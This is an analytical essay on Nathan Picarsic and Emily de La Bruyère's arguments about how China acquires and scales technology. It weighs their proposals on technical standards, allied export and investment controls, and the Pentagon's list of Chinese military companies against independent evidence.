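# Nathan Picarsic's proposals for countering China in technology

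## How Picarsic and de La Bruyère think China competes

Nathan Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyère are analysts of China's economic and military strategy who publish most of their work together. They argue that China wins contests in technology by acquiring other countries' inventions and applying them at a scale and price that the inventors cannot match. They think US policy mistakenly treats the contest as a race to invent. Their proposals follow from this view and cover technical standards (the agreed specifications that let products and systems work together), trade and investment restrictions, and how the US government should organize itself against China.

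### The authors and their firm

Picarsic and de La Bruyère are senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that works on foreign policy and national security. In a press release announcing their arrival, the institute stressed their use of Chinese-language sources and credited them as the first Western analysts to document China Standards 2035, a national standards plan (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2020).

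They also founded Horizon Advisory, a consultancy with clients in industry and government. Horizon calls itself a provider of "geopolitical and supply chain intelligence" on the site of *The Chip Risk Monitor*, its service that scores Chinese semiconductor companies by the risk they pose to anyone who deals with them. In November 2023, it rated Shenzhen AVIC Military Semiconductor, a supplier of military electronics, a "severe risk". According to Horizon's *AVIC Profile*, the company was on neither the Commerce Department's nor the Treasury's list of restricted Chinese firms. The February 2024 issue of Horizon's *Monthly Note* names two remedies for such risks: updated government regulation and supplier vetting "like that provided by the Horizon Advisory team".

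Horizon sells the kind of monitoring that its founders' proposals call for. Picarsic (2021), in *U.S. Investment in China's Capital Markets and Military-Industrial Complex*, told a commission that advises Congress that understanding China's position in world finance would require "detailed monitoring". Two years later the pair asked for closer watch on China's companies, industries and laboratories, and de La Bruyere and Picarsic (2026), in *Going on the Offensive*, want the Pentagon to track China's planning system. Stricter rules would also give companies more reason to pay for vetting. Picarsic has a further stake in US industrial policy because he manages Futura, a fund that invests in early-stage industrial firms, according to Townhall's *About Nathan Picarsic*. These interests are a reason to look for outside confirmation of figures that come from Horizon, including some of the important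 ones, but they do not make the diagnosis wrong.

### From acquisition to leverage

De La Bruyère's own testimony to a Senate committee, *Innovation in the Crosshairs* (2025), gives the fullest account of how China obtains technology. De La Bruyère lists illegal means, chiefly espionage by hackers and human agents, but says that much of the acquisition is legal. Chinese firms buy foreign companies, sometimes out of bankruptcy. They also enter joint ventures, recruit staff, take stakes in investment funds, and bring lawsuits in which the other side has to disclose documents. The Chinese government requires foreign companies to share technology in return for access to its market, and offers them incentives to move their research to China.

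In one of de La Bruyère's cases, the carmaker Geely bought Terrafugia in 2017. Terrafugia was a struggling American flying-car start-up that had contributed to work for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and it has since reportedly moved part of its operations and intellectual property to China. In another, from the early 2000s, low costs and government incentives drew the drug company Eli Lilly to set up a research-services company in a Shanghai technology park. Other multinationals followed, and former employees of Lilly, Merck, AstraZeneca and Pfizer later founded many of the Chinese firms that now compete with them. De La Bruyère presents this as the result of deliberate policy, but the facts she gives also fit the ordinary spread of skills, in which people learn a trade at one firm and leave to start another.

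Once Chinese firms have a technology, state subsidies and a protected home market let them produce it in volume at low prices. *Commanding Heights* (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, July 2023), Picarsic and de La Bruyère's joint written testimony, quotes an official of China's economic planning agency as saying that market share matters more than short-term profit in some strategic markets. They trace China's wider aim to "Two Markets, Two Resources", a doctrine in official use since 1981. On their reading, planners following it should build nearly complete supply chains at home while gaining influence over those abroad. Foreign buyers come to depend on Chinese suppliers, and Beijing can then threaten to withhold supply. The 2026 paper cites China's restrictions on critical minerals such as gallium and germanium as an actual case.

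De La Bruyère's leading example is solar power. Bell Labs in New Jersey made the first practical solar cell, and China now owns "some 90 percent" of the global solar supply chain. She cites a Horizon report for the figure, but an independent estimate supports it. The market research firm Bernreuter Research, cited by CNN (2021), put China's share of world capacity at between 71 and 97 percent, depending on the component. There is also evidence of state support. A summary of another Horizon report, Coalition for Prosperous America's *Sunburn*, reports that the manufacturers LONGi and JA Solar received subsidies of $189.4 million and $191 million in 2023, and describes firms selling below cost to drive out competitors.

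The solar example supports the claims about scale and market control fairly well. It gives less support to the claim about acquisition, because de La Bruyère does not trace how the technology got from New Jersey to China, and an invention can spread without anyone siphoning it. She also does not describe a case in which Beijing used its position in solar to extract something from a customer. She gives similar accounts of 5G networks and the AI company DeepSeek.

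### Military-civil fusion and the role of the state

The military side of the argument rests on military-civil fusion, China's strategy of sharing technology, money and facilities between its military and civilian sectors. According to Picarsic, Hu Jintao introduced the concept in the 1990s, a party congress formally called for it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. An older policy had encouraged arms factories to make civilian goods too, whereas fusion is supposed to move resources in both directions continuously.

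Independent writers agree that China's military-civil fusion strategy is real and large. Kania (2023) found that parts of it copy American initiatives but called it "more ambitious by far" because it covers data, capital and personnel as well as equipment. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, credits it with speeding up the modernization of China's armed forces. Picarsic and de La Bruyère go further, arguing in The American Interest (2020) that fusion eliminates the distinction between commerce and conflict. They rely on a formula by the Chinese scholar Ma Qingfeng, in which "the civilian is military" and the military is for civilian use. They repeated the line in 2023, and a House committee then used it from their testimony in its own strategy report, according to Horizon Advisory's *Monthly Note* (January 2024). One scholar's formula is weak evidence for a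 claim about a whole economy, and how far fusion reaches in practice remains in dispute.

Picarsic and de La Bruyère call the economic side of the system "State led, Enterprise driven". The government sets priorities and supplies money and protection, while companies make the deals and sell the products. De La Bruyère's example is Suzhou Innolight, which makes optical modules for data centers. Its founder began his career in the United States and returned to China in 2008 under a government talent program. He started the company with backing from the Suzhou government and from a venture capital firm with a presence in California. Alphabet's growth fund later invested, Chinese reports name Google and Amazon as customers, and in 2022 China's industry ministry designated the firm a "single champion". The state helped launch Innolight and supported it against competitors without needing to run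 it, and American investors and customers provided much of its other support.

### The evidence from research spending and prizes

*Commanding Heights* uses spending figures to argue that China's preference for application is lasting. Picarsic and de La Bruyère report that China has spent about 10 percent of its research and development money on basic research for some 20 years, while other developed economies spend "upwards of 70 percent" in particular fields. They take this as evidence against the view that China copies only until it can invent for itself, because on that view the share spent on basic research would have risen as China's capacity grew.

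The Chinese figure is, if anything, too high. Basic research received 6.5 percent of China's R&D spending in 2021, according to Chik's *China makes big leap forward in basic research spending*, and 6.91 percent in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *China's Expenditure on Research and Experimental Development (R&D) Exceeded 3.6 Trillion Yuan* (2025). ORBIT's *China Sets New Record in R&D Investment, Outlines Innovation Strategy Through 2030* reports that China's science minister gave a figure of 7.08 percent for 2025. That was the first year above 7 percent, but it was still below the government's goal of 8 percent.

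The comparison with other countries is much weaker, because it sets a share of all national spending against a share within selected fields. Picarsic and de La Bruyère's own note, which is misnumbered in the web version, gives a lower figure, with basic and applied research together taking slightly over half of US federal research money in 2018. Even that figure overstates the US emphasis on research, because it leaves out business. Figures in the National Science Foundation's *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise* imply that businesses carried out about four-fifths of the $923 billion of US research and development in 2022, yet they funded only 35 percent of basic research in 2023. The basic-research share for the whole US economy must therefore be lower than the share in the federal budget. China probably does lean more toward development than the United States does, but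 the difference is far smaller than the gap between 10 and 70 percent.

The trend also gives some support to the view, which Picarsic and de La Bruyère reject, that China will shift toward basic research, though the shift is slow. China's basic research budget grew by about half in four years, from 182 billion yuan in 2021 to nearly 280 billion in 2025. Xinhua reported that in 2024 spending grew by 10.7 percent on basic research and 17.6 percent on applied research, against 7.6 percent on development.

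Their other evidence comes from the roughly 200 national science prizes that China's science ministry gave each year. Between 2000 and 2019, the great majority went to a category close to experimental development, and the fewest to one close to basic research. They infer that applied work carries the most prestige in Chinese science. That is plausible, but the counts also depend on how many prizes the ministry chooses to offer in each category.

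Neither the spending figures nor the prizes can establish where the underlying ideas came from. A country can spend heavily on development because it is applying foreign inventions or because its very large manufacturing sector is improving its own products, and the figures and prizes would look the same in either case.

### A China that leads in research

Testimony submitted for the same House hearing includes a finding that is harder to reconcile with the thesis. In *Emerging Technology and the Failure of US Export Control Policies* (2023), Stephen Coonen, a former Pentagon official who resigned in protest at export policy, cites the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, which found that China had a "stunning lead" in research in 37 of 44 critical technologies. Coonen sees no conflict between this lead and China's acquisition of foreign technology. He argues that American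 research and technology helped produce the lead, and cites reporting that US software assisted China's work on hypersonic weapons.

Part of Picarsic and de La Bruyère's thesis holds even if China develops some technology itself. If what counts is who builds the factories and wins the customers, it matters little whether the idea came from Boston or Beijing. The pair have also partly changed their view. De La Bruyère acknowledges that China places selective bets on fields such as materials science, where being first can be decisive. *China Could Win AI Fight*, their 2025 op-ed for the Daily Caller, describes China as combining technologies developed "both at home and abroad", and their 2026 paper calls China increasingly a peer in science and technology.

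In an earlier, stronger version of their thesis, Picarsic and de La Bruyère wrote in 2023 that China competes "not by inventing innovative technology" but by transferring it from abroad, and that it is downstream of other countries' research. The claim that China is downstream doesn't hold in the fields where it leads the research, which are most of the critical ones. In those fields, the case for guarding American inventions is much weaker, but the case for competing in production still holds.

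### Activation instead of containment

If Picarsic and de La Bruyère are right that China harvests foreign research and applies it more cheaply, a larger American research budget may simply give China more to harvest. Horizon Advisory accordingly faulted a Commerce Department report on the chip industry for focusing on promoting technology at the expense of protecting it. But the argument holds only if China gains more from an extra dollar of American research than the United States does. Picarsic and de La Bruyère give examples of leakage but do not estimate the relative gains. In the Bay Area Council Economic Institute's *China's Innovation Challenge* (2026), Sean Randolph draws the opposite lesson from China's rise, calling for more US investment in research and more global partnerships.

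Picarsic and de La Bruyère do not want to return to containment, the Cold War policy of isolating the Soviet bloc. Mike Gallagher (2023) drew the Cold War comparison in *Chairman Gallagher's Opening Remarks at the "Commanding Heights" Hearing*, saying that the United States won in part by controlling cutting-edge technology. Picarsic had already argued that this method would not work against China. Trade made up around 5 percent of Soviet economic activity, whereas China's trade has exceeded 30 percent of its output since the early 1990s, and 128 countries trade more with China than with the United States. Exchange with the Soviet Union also ran largely through channels that Washington could regulate, while much of the exchange with China runs through private supply chains and university contacts that Washington can hardly see.

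Their alternative to containment is "activation", in which the government would use disclosure rules, penalties and incentives to get companies, investors and allies to work against China's system in their own interest. Under de La Bruyère's plan, for instance, companies that put research or production in China would lose access to federal contracts and tax credits. They want the pressure to fall on what they call the core, the state bodies and funds that coordinate and finance Chinese technology. Activation differs less from containment than the terms suggest, since most of the detailed recommendations in *Commanding Heights* are for tighter restrictions, while the passages on drawing out the strengths of American business are general.

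### The tools they want to change

An export control is a rule requiring a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the main US system. Goods that are not on its control list can generally be sent to China without a licence, and Coonen complained in 2023 that the list left out nearly all emerging technologies. He added that when exporters did need a licence for militarily useful technology, the government approved more than 91 percent of transfers to China. Defenders of the system reply that companies do not apply for licences they expect the government to refuse.

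The Entity List, an entity-based control, is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence. Picarsic and de La Bruyère prefer sector-based controls, which cover a whole field of technology regardless of the recipient, because a listed company can obtain goods through subsidiaries and third parties, or another Chinese firm can take over its role.

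A separate body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), has reviewed foreign investments in the country for security risks since 1975, on the reasoning that an investor may gain access to sensitive technology, infrastructure or data. Picarsic's 2021 testimony was mainly about investment in the other direction, from American funds and retirement accounts into Chinese companies with military ties.

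## Germany: common standards and allied controls

American limits on technology for China achieve little if a German company supplies the same technology. Picarsic and de La Bruyère addressed this problem in *Made in Germany, Co-opted by China* (2020), a report for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD). They want Washington and Berlin to share evidence about Chinese industrial policy, adopt common controls on exports and investment, and coordinate through NATO. Much of the report concerns technical standards, which they see as the main goal of China's industrial plans.

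### How a standard gives power

In a 2022 chapter for the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), an American research institute, De La Bruyère explains why technical standards matter. If a 5G standard includes a method that Huawei has patented, everyone who builds 5G equipment must pay Huawei for a licence, and Huawei gains an advantage in selling its own equipment. The advantage lasts because other products come to depend on the standard, and replacing it would mean changing them too. In digital fields, whoever sets the standard can often steer later inventions.

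Companies and national bodies formally agree on some standards in organizations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Others spread informally because enough people use them, as when a Chinese contractor builds a railway to Chinese specifications and the owner must then buy matching parts. China's population of 1.4 billion gives it an advantage in spreading standards informally.

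Chinese writers make large claims about the importance of standards. *Beijing's Two Voices in Telecommunications* (Doshi, de La Bruyère and colleagues, 2021), which Picarsic co-wrote, quotes the saying that those "who set the standards gain the world". Such sayings are evidence of ambition, but they are little evidence of how far China can achieve it.

### Germany as source, channel and rival

The 2020 report focuses on Made in China 2025, China's 2015 plan to lead in ten fields of advanced manufacturing. Picarsic and de La Bruyère argue that Chinese planners treat Germany as a source of technology, a channel for spreading Chinese standards to the rest of Europe, and a rival to overtake.

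Their broadest evidence for the first claim is a finding by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German think tank, that 64 percent of the Chinese acquisitions it analyzed in Germany between 2014 and 2017 were in fields covered by the plan. Energy-saving and electric vehicles were the largest group, ahead of electrical equipment. The figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the ten fields include many of German industry's strengths, and a buyer with no interest in the plan might choose the same firms. The share rose markedly after China announced the plan, which is better evidence that policy guided the buyers.

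Some of the deals are stronger evidence than others. The appliance maker Midea bought KUKA, a leading German robot manufacturer, in a takeover agreed in 2016. KUKA later formed a joint venture with Chang'an Industry, whose parent is a state arms company, and Chinese state media presented the venture as a model of military-civil fusion. The venture links KUKA to the arms industry, but Picarsic and de La Bruyère do not show that any KUKA technology was used in a weapon. Their example of FEUER powertrain, a crankshaft maker, is more direct. China's Haowu Group took a 50 percent stake in the company in 2017 and set up a joint venture in China, and two years later a provincial military-civil fusion fund acquired the Chinese project.

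Their example of evasion is Geely's purchase of nearly 10 percent of Daimler in February 2018. They write that the stake escaped German review because review began at 10 percent, but the threshold at the time was 25 percent. Germany lowered it to 10 percent, for sensitive sectors, in December 2018. The case still shows that a large minority holding could go unreviewed. By 2020 the two companies had announced a joint venture in electric cars.

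Gas turbines are the clearest example of a foreign technology supplier becoming a rival to its Chinese partner. In 2001 China's planners set out to trade market access for foreign turbine technology, and Siemens worked with Shanghai Electric on that basis. In 2014 Shanghai Electric bought 40 percent of an Italian competitor, Ansaldo Energia, and ended its dependence on Siemens. A Chinese trade outlet said that Siemens "suffered the most". Siemens evidently still considered the business worthwhile, because in 2018 it agreed to help another Chinese state company develop heavy turbines.

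The 2020 report bases its claim that Germany is a channel largely on Chinese talk of "docking" Industry 4.0, Germany's program for digital manufacturing, into the Chinese plan. The NBR chapter has better evidence. Germany holds more leadership posts in ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), than any other country. Since 2011 its national standards institute, DIN, has run a joint commission with China's standards agency, whose work feeds into ISO and the IEC. In 2019 the partners added a group to build support for joint positions in ISO and counter resistance to them. Some German participants attributed the commission's creation to pressure from the Chinese government. Germany may also gain, since its exporters benefit when Chinese rules match international ones.

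### LOGINK and the ports

The authors' main example of a standard spreading through use is LOGINK, a logistics data network under China's transport ministry and economic planning agency. It gathers data on vehicle locations, port and railway activity, customs, and transport companies' credit ratings. A port that joins supplies its own data and comes to rely on the network for information and services. The network becomes more useful to its members as others join, and its way of recording and exchanging data can become the standard.

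By 2020 more than 30 ports outside China, most of them in Asia, fed data into LOGINK. Hamburg had signed a cooperation agreement, and Bremen had begun joining. LOGINK was also developing rules for logistics data with an international association of port systems, which expected the results to inform ISO standards. Picarsic and de La Bruyère feared that Beijing would see the world's trade in detail and could give Chinese firms better information than their competitors. They said the network made this possible but cited no case of it happening.

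Congress acted against such platforms in a defense law of December 2023. The law bars the Pentagon from new contracts with any entity that supplies data to the platforms, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a customs reference site. A second provision takes away all federal grants from a covered organization while it uses such a platform, according to the text on Wifcon, a federal contracting site. Covered organizations include port authorities that receive certain federal port funds, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Prohibited Platforms*. The law matches the authors' warnings, but that does not show that the warnings influenced it.

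LOGINK has since shrunk. A Reuters investigation found frozen partnerships, abandoned offices and a company caught up in lawsuits, according to the Israeli newspaper Maariv's *נשק העל" המסחרי של סין איים על העולם*. Skai.gr's *Το «υπερόπλο» που εξαφανίστηκε* (2026) reported in October that the platform had in effect stopped operating internationally. American pressure may have contributed, which would mean that early action worked. But the retreat weakens the larger argument, because LOGINK was supposed to show how a Chinese system becomes hard to leave, and its foreign partners managed without it.

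### Common controls and the example of COCOM

Washington can stop American firms from entering Chinese joint ventures, but it cannot stop German firms. American restrictions make China's offers more attractive to German companies, which face fewer competitors for them and so have more reason to lobby Berlin against controls. In the FDD report, Picarsic and de La Bruyère therefore argue that the American and German governments should act together.

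The precedent is COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies, including West Germany, limited technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949. Members agreed on common lists of goods, and any one government could block an exception. They dissolved COCOM in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, also has common lists, but each government makes its own licensing decisions.

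Picarsic and de La Bruyère value COCOM as an example of allies restricting trade together, though they note that it too suffered from poor coordination. They think its methods now cover only part of the problem, because China acquires technology by investing as well as by importing. Requiring licences to export robots, for example, would not have stopped Midea from buying the company that made them.

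They therefore want export controls and investment reviews to use common definitions that cover technology, infrastructure and data. Governments would write the definitions into EU and US-EU agreements, and Washington would raise them in trade negotiations. A joint US-German intelligence task force would study Chinese investment across the EU. The two governments would also share with other European states evidence of subsidies and forced technology transfer, and official Chinese documents that show what Beijing intends.

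NATO would start with a shared list of Chinese military companies and military-civil fusion entities that operate in member countries or alongside their firms. Members might also invest in protecting critical technology and data, and would review their armed forces with long-term competition in mind. NATO is a reasonable place to share the list, but it does not license exports or make trade policy, so other bodies would have to turn the information into rules. The EU handles trade for its members, some of which are outside NATO.

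The plan's main weakness is that it gives German companies little reason to agree. According to the report, these companies resist controls because business with China is profitable. Better evidence might persuade ministers that the long-term cost of that business is too high, but it would not replace a carmaker's lost sales. The report contains no plan for compensating firms or for sharing the losses among allies.

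### How allies might write standards

The 2020 report covers the danger of Chinese standards in much more detail than how allies should produce their own. It recommends that allies build economies of scale and offer alternatives, but it names no institution to do this. In *China's Strategic Aims in Africa*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress, De La Bruyère (2020) also treats standards as a Chinese aim. She proposes there a small office under the President to design an overall strategy toward China, which leaves the question of allied standards open.

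She made concrete proposals in the NBR chapter two years later. Standards organizations would have to publish who proposed each standard. The United States and its allies would end bilateral standards cooperation with the Chinese government, and would bar Chinese entities from their domestic standards organizations if those entities had military ties, abused human rights or were under Communist Party control. The same governments would also set up and fund a new organization of government and industry representatives to draft standards in strategic fields.

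The publication rule would be useful whoever is right about China, because outsiders often cannot tell who wrote a standard. The membership ban is harder to apply. De La Bruyère argues that Beijing can direct even private Chinese companies, and if she is right, a test of party control could exclude nearly all of them. Ending bilateral cooperation would also close the German-Chinese commission, through which Germany can influence Chinese rules.

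In *Wiring a 6G world* (2023), an article for the Hinrich Foundation, the pair predict that the next generation of mobile networks will split into a Chinese system and one or more alternatives, so that Apple might need different motherboards for different markets. They fault Western governments and companies for failing to agree among themselves, and mention that Qualcomm and Ericsson differ over when 6G should launch. The article has no detailed plan for fixing this. Tim Ruhlig (2023) told the same commission that Europeans fear the fragmentation of standards as well as the loss of their own influence.

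### The dispute over the standards bodies

Much of the alarm in Washington concerned China Standards 2035, which Picarsic and de La Bruyère thought might become the next stage of Made in China 2025. China Standards 2035 was a research project that the national standards agency began in 2018. Ministries and local offices that stood to lose power resisted its proposals to give industry a larger role. China never published a plan under that name and instead issued a national standards strategy in October 2021.

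In *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy*, Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021) found that the strategy was mixed. It gives companies a larger role in a system that the state still guides, and aims to match 85 percent of Chinese standards to international ones. It also promotes Chinese standards work along the Belt and Road, China's program of infrastructure projects abroad. Picarsic and de La Bruyère were right that a national push was coming, and had allowed that it might take another form, but it was less centralized than the talk of a master plan had suggested.

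In *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination*, Naomi Wilson had warned American officials not to believe "China's own hype". Wilson worked for the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members have an interest in open global standards. She argued that experts accept proposals by consensus and that companies are free to ignore the resulting standards. China pays its firms according to how many proposals they submit, and many are poor.

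Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, tested the claim of manipulation against comments that 15 US organizations, mostly industry associations, had sent to a federal agency. Only one described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said the concern existed. Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that the sample is small and that firms with business in China may have kept quiet, but private conversations with standards professionals gave them the same impression.

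They think Washington could do more harm than Beijing by cutting public funding for standards bodies or trying to exclude Chinese participants. They would rather survey participants to find where manipulation happens and help smaller American companies take part, since keeping one engineer active in standards work can cost more than $300,000 a year. Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist, also considers overreaction the main danger.

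The best reply is in de La Bruyère's NBR chapter. She concedes that China's current influence is limited, with Chinese-led standards making up about 2 percent of the international total, but argues that its presence is growing fast and that its delegates work together. One ISO delegate told her, "other countries' delegates act like individuals. China's act like a group." In 2016, almost all Chinese companies backed Huawei's preferred coding method for 5G. Under the resulting compromise, 5G uses that method for control signals and a rival one for user data.

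Her argument about growth is weaker for ISO than for telecommunications. She reports that the number of ISO committees and subcommittees run by China rose 73 percent between 2011 and 2020, and ranks China second to Germany. Sheehan and Feldgoise rank China sixth in 2021, when it ran 69, slightly fewer than in 2016. The two rankings are hard to reconcile, but if the second count is right, China's growth came mostly in the early years and then stopped.

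De La Bruyère counted 44 leadership posts in 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile network standards. China held 15 of them and the United States held 9. Phones and networks have to work together, so a company cannot easily ignore the agreed standard. Sheehan and Feldgoise accept this and want closer monitoring in telecommunications. The evidence is much stronger for paying particular attention to mobile networks than for a general campaign against Chinese participation in standards bodies.

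### What governments have done since 2020

The Biden administration's national standards strategy of May 2023 came closer to the critics' advice. It kept private companies in the lead and promised more research funding, wider participation and better training. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is more confrontational and directs officials to counter authoritarian influence in international standards bodies. Neither document creates the allied drafting organization that de La Bruyère proposed. In Europe, China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch network of China specialists, has proposed making standards part of EU industrial policy, controlling technology transfers and aligning priorities with allies.

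Germany has moved slowly against Huawei. The 2020 report described the company as well established there, with its European headquarters in Düsseldorf and a cloud partnership with Deutsche Telekom. In July 2024 the German government and the country's network operators agreed to remove critical Huawei and ZTE components from the core of 5G networks by the end of 2026. They also agreed to replace the two companies' management software in the rest of the network by the end of 2029, but much of the other equipment, such as antennas, can stay. Berlin accepted the security concern but stopped short of the full break that Washington had sought.

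Allied export controls have advanced furthest in equipment for making chips. Japan and the Netherlands introduced licence requirements for advanced machines in 2023, after the United States had tightened its own rules. The Dutch controls matter to Germany because German firms supply lasers and optics to ASML, the leading Dutch manufacturer. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands adopted these controls without a new COCOM, partly because few countries make such machines. Controls on cars, machinery or ordinary electronics would need many more governments to agree. The AI Action Plan also relies on pressure. If allies supply what US companies may not, it proposes imposing tariffs and extending American rules to foreign-made goods.

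## The list of Chinese military companies: investment limits and government reform

Restrictions on technology do not stop American money from reaching Chinese companies with military ties. Picarsic testified about this problem in March 2021, and in May he and de La Bruyère published *Defusing Military-Civil Fusion*, an FDD report on the Pentagon's list of such companies.

### A list without a method

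In a defense law for fiscal year 1999, Congress gave the Pentagon until March 2001 to name the "Communist Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The Pentagon published no list for two decades. In September 2019 four members of Congress from both parties pressed the defense secretary for it, and in June 2020 the Pentagon released the first 20 names. Four more batches brought the total to 44 by early 2021. The companies named included China's big state-owned arms groups, but also Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and CRRC, which supplies subway cars to Boston.

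The Pentagon did not explain how it had chosen the companies, or whether a listing extended to their subsidiaries and joint ventures. A listing carried no automatic penalty, but the 1999 law let the President use emergency economic powers against the companies. President Trump used such powers in November 2020, when he issued Executive Order 13959, which barred Americans from trading in the companies' securities and set dates for selling existing holdings. Picarsic and de La Bruyère wanted the ban to cover private equity and private debt as well.

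Congress then created a second list through Section 1260H of the defense law for fiscal year 2021, which requires the Pentagon to publish the list every year until the end of 2030. The original definition covered companies that China's armed forces own or control, and "military-civil fusion contributors". A company could count as a contributor if it had a research partnership with the industry ministry, a site in a military-civil fusion zone, or a licence to produce weapons. The section requires only publication, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that it has no equivalent of the emergency powers in the 1999 law.

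### From an index fund to a weapons laboratory

Picarsic's main example begins with an American saving for retirement through Vanguard's Emerging Markets Stock Index fund, which held shares in Lier Chemical, a Chinese pesticide maker. Lier's controlling shareholder is Sichuan Jiuyuan Investment Holding Group, which belongs to the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP). CAEP leads China's nuclear weapons research and also works on directed-energy weapons. CAEP was on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but neither CAEP nor Lier was on the Pentagon's list.

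This could happen without anyone at Vanguard picking Lier. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021), before which Picarsic testified, found that unregulated index providers had gained great influence over where American savings go. Passive funds copy the indices and active managers try to beat them, so adding Chinese shares to an index automatically sends American money toward those companies.

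Picarsic does not estimate how much the money helped the laboratory. An index fund usually buys its shares from other investors, so the money goes to them, not to Lier. Demand from funds can still help indirectly by raising Lier's share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise capital later and increases the value of CAEP's stake. Picarsic also argues that once people's retirement savings depend on the growth of a Chinese military company, they and their fund managers have a reason to resist restrictions on it.

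### Choosing which companies to target

Picarsic and de La Bruyère doubt that adding Lier to the list would solve much, because China has too many companies with military ties for the Pentagon to find them all, and new subsidiaries keep appearing. They want the Pentagon to rank its targets by three criteria.

- **Role:** Some companies collect technology, while others apply it to practical ends such as a military system. The appliers come first because they threaten US interests most directly.
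- **Field:** Priority goes to fields that the United States needs for its future power, such as satellites, sensors and logistics networks.
- **Dependence:** A company matters more if it controls part of a supply chain that the United States or its allies rely on.

They do not score individual companies, but their evidence is enough to apply the criteria roughly to two of them. BDStar, a Beijing company, ranks high on role and field because it developed a chip for Beidou, China's alternative to GPS, which serves both military aircraft and civilian users. Its subsidiaries had offices and a research center in Silicon Valley, but the report does not show that American customers depended on them. China Northern Rare Earth, another of the Vanguard fund's holdings, ranks high on dependence because US weapons contain rare-earth magnets and China dominates rare-earth refining. However, it supplies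 materials and does not obviously apply military technology.

Picarsic's method would leave Lier, his most striking example, until last. Pesticides are not a priority field, and he gives no sign that the United States depends on Lier for them. He also classes CAEP's investment arm as a collector, to be dealt with after the appliers.

The criteria are not weighted, so it is unclear from them whether BDStar or the rare-earth producer should come first. Dependence is also an awkward reason for imposing penalties, because cutting off a Chinese refiner that American arms makers need hurts them until they have another supplier. The Pentagon's June 2026 list, published in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), names neither CAEP nor any of the three companies.

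### American money in China

Picarsic was also worried about venture capital, where investors disclose much less than on stock exchanges. American firms had invested alongside Chinese government guidance funds, which are state-backed and invest in priority industries, and had sometimes helped manage them. One example is IDG Capital, whose investors included Texas public pension funds and a children's hospital in Philadelphia. IDG backed ASR Microelectronics, a contributor to fusion programs. Another ASR investor ran a guidance fund, although Picarsic acknowledges in a footnote that public records did not show whether that fund had paid for the stake.

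He asked Congress to fund reporting on fusion companies and their American investors, and wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to require disclosure. He also proposed restricting outbound investment that directly supported Chinese military work, starting with applied research organizations and the firms that assemble weapons systems. In the 2023 testimony *Commanding Heights*, the pair favored limits on whole sectors, based on China's own definitions of critical technology.

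Their example in 2023 was Hesai, a Chinese maker of lidar, the laser sensors that self-driving cars use to detect objects. Hesai listed its shares in New York that February, the same month a new House committee held its first hearing on the threat from China's Communist Party. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley underwrote the sale. Picarsic and de La Bruyère wanted the SEC to make Chinese companies disclose in detail their ties to the state, the military and the surveillance system before raising money in the United States. Such a rule would have informed investors but not stopped the sale. Hesai's prospectus had already warned of risks from China's law against foreign sanctions, and the offering went smoothly.

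The US government has since begun screening outbound investment by sector. Under Treasury rules in force since January 2025, Americans may not make certain investments in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology or artificial intelligence, and must report others. In December 2025 Congress put the program into law, added hypersonic systems and high-performance computing, and gave the Treasury 450 days to write new rules. The program resembles the pair's 2023 proposal, but it exempts publicly traded securities. An index fund could therefore buy shares in Lier even if the rules covered pesticides.

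In June 2021 President Biden tied the 2020 trading ban to a separate Treasury list of companies in the defense and surveillance sectors, instead of to Pentagon listings. Americans can therefore hold shares in a company on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list unless the Treasury has listed it too.

Picarsic's broadest proposal was for Congress to openly debate China's permanent normal trade relations with the United States. China has had this status since it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its goods therefore qualify for ordinary tariff rates without a yearly review. Picarsic argued that the assumptions behind the policy had proved false, but he did not call for its repeal. Lawmakers introduced a bill to revoke the status in January 2025, but China still had it at the end of that year. By then it had less practical value, because presidents since 2018 had used other powers to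 put heavy extra tariffs on Chinese goods.

### Chinese money in American funds

Chinese investors also put money into the United States. In *The Weaponization of Capital* (2022), an FDD memo, the pair estimate that these investors took stakes worth more than $7.4 billion in US-based private equity and venture capital funds over ten years. The investors were limited partners, who supply money but do not manage the fund. China's sovereign wealth fund, for example, has invested this way with Blackstone and Carlyle. Between 2007 and 2019, the funds it backed took part in at least 613 deals outside China, 177 of them in the United States.

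Limited partners often receive regular reports on the companies in a fund's portfolio. The pair worry that a state that invests in many funds could combine these reports to see which technologies are succeeding, and direct its own research accordingly. They acknowledge that there is little evidence that China does this, describing the vulnerabilities as "largely theoretical" and Beijing's use of the information as conjecture. The sums are also small, at about a quarter of one percent of the $3 trillion that such funds held in 2018, though a small stake may be enough to obtain the reports.

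Picarsic and de La Bruyère want CFIUS to review limited partners whose stakes give them indirect access to critical technology. They also want the SEC to make funds disclose investors with ties to the Communist Party or to military-civil fusion. Under CFIUS's rules, investors who get access to a company's nonpublic technical information already can't use the exemption for passive investors. The gap is therefore narrower than the memo implies, and mostly concerns financial and commercial information. When President Biden issued new guidance to CFIUS in 2022, Picarsic told The China Project that this indirect route remained "completely untouched" (*Under-the-radar private Chinese investments are a blind spot for U.S. regulators*).

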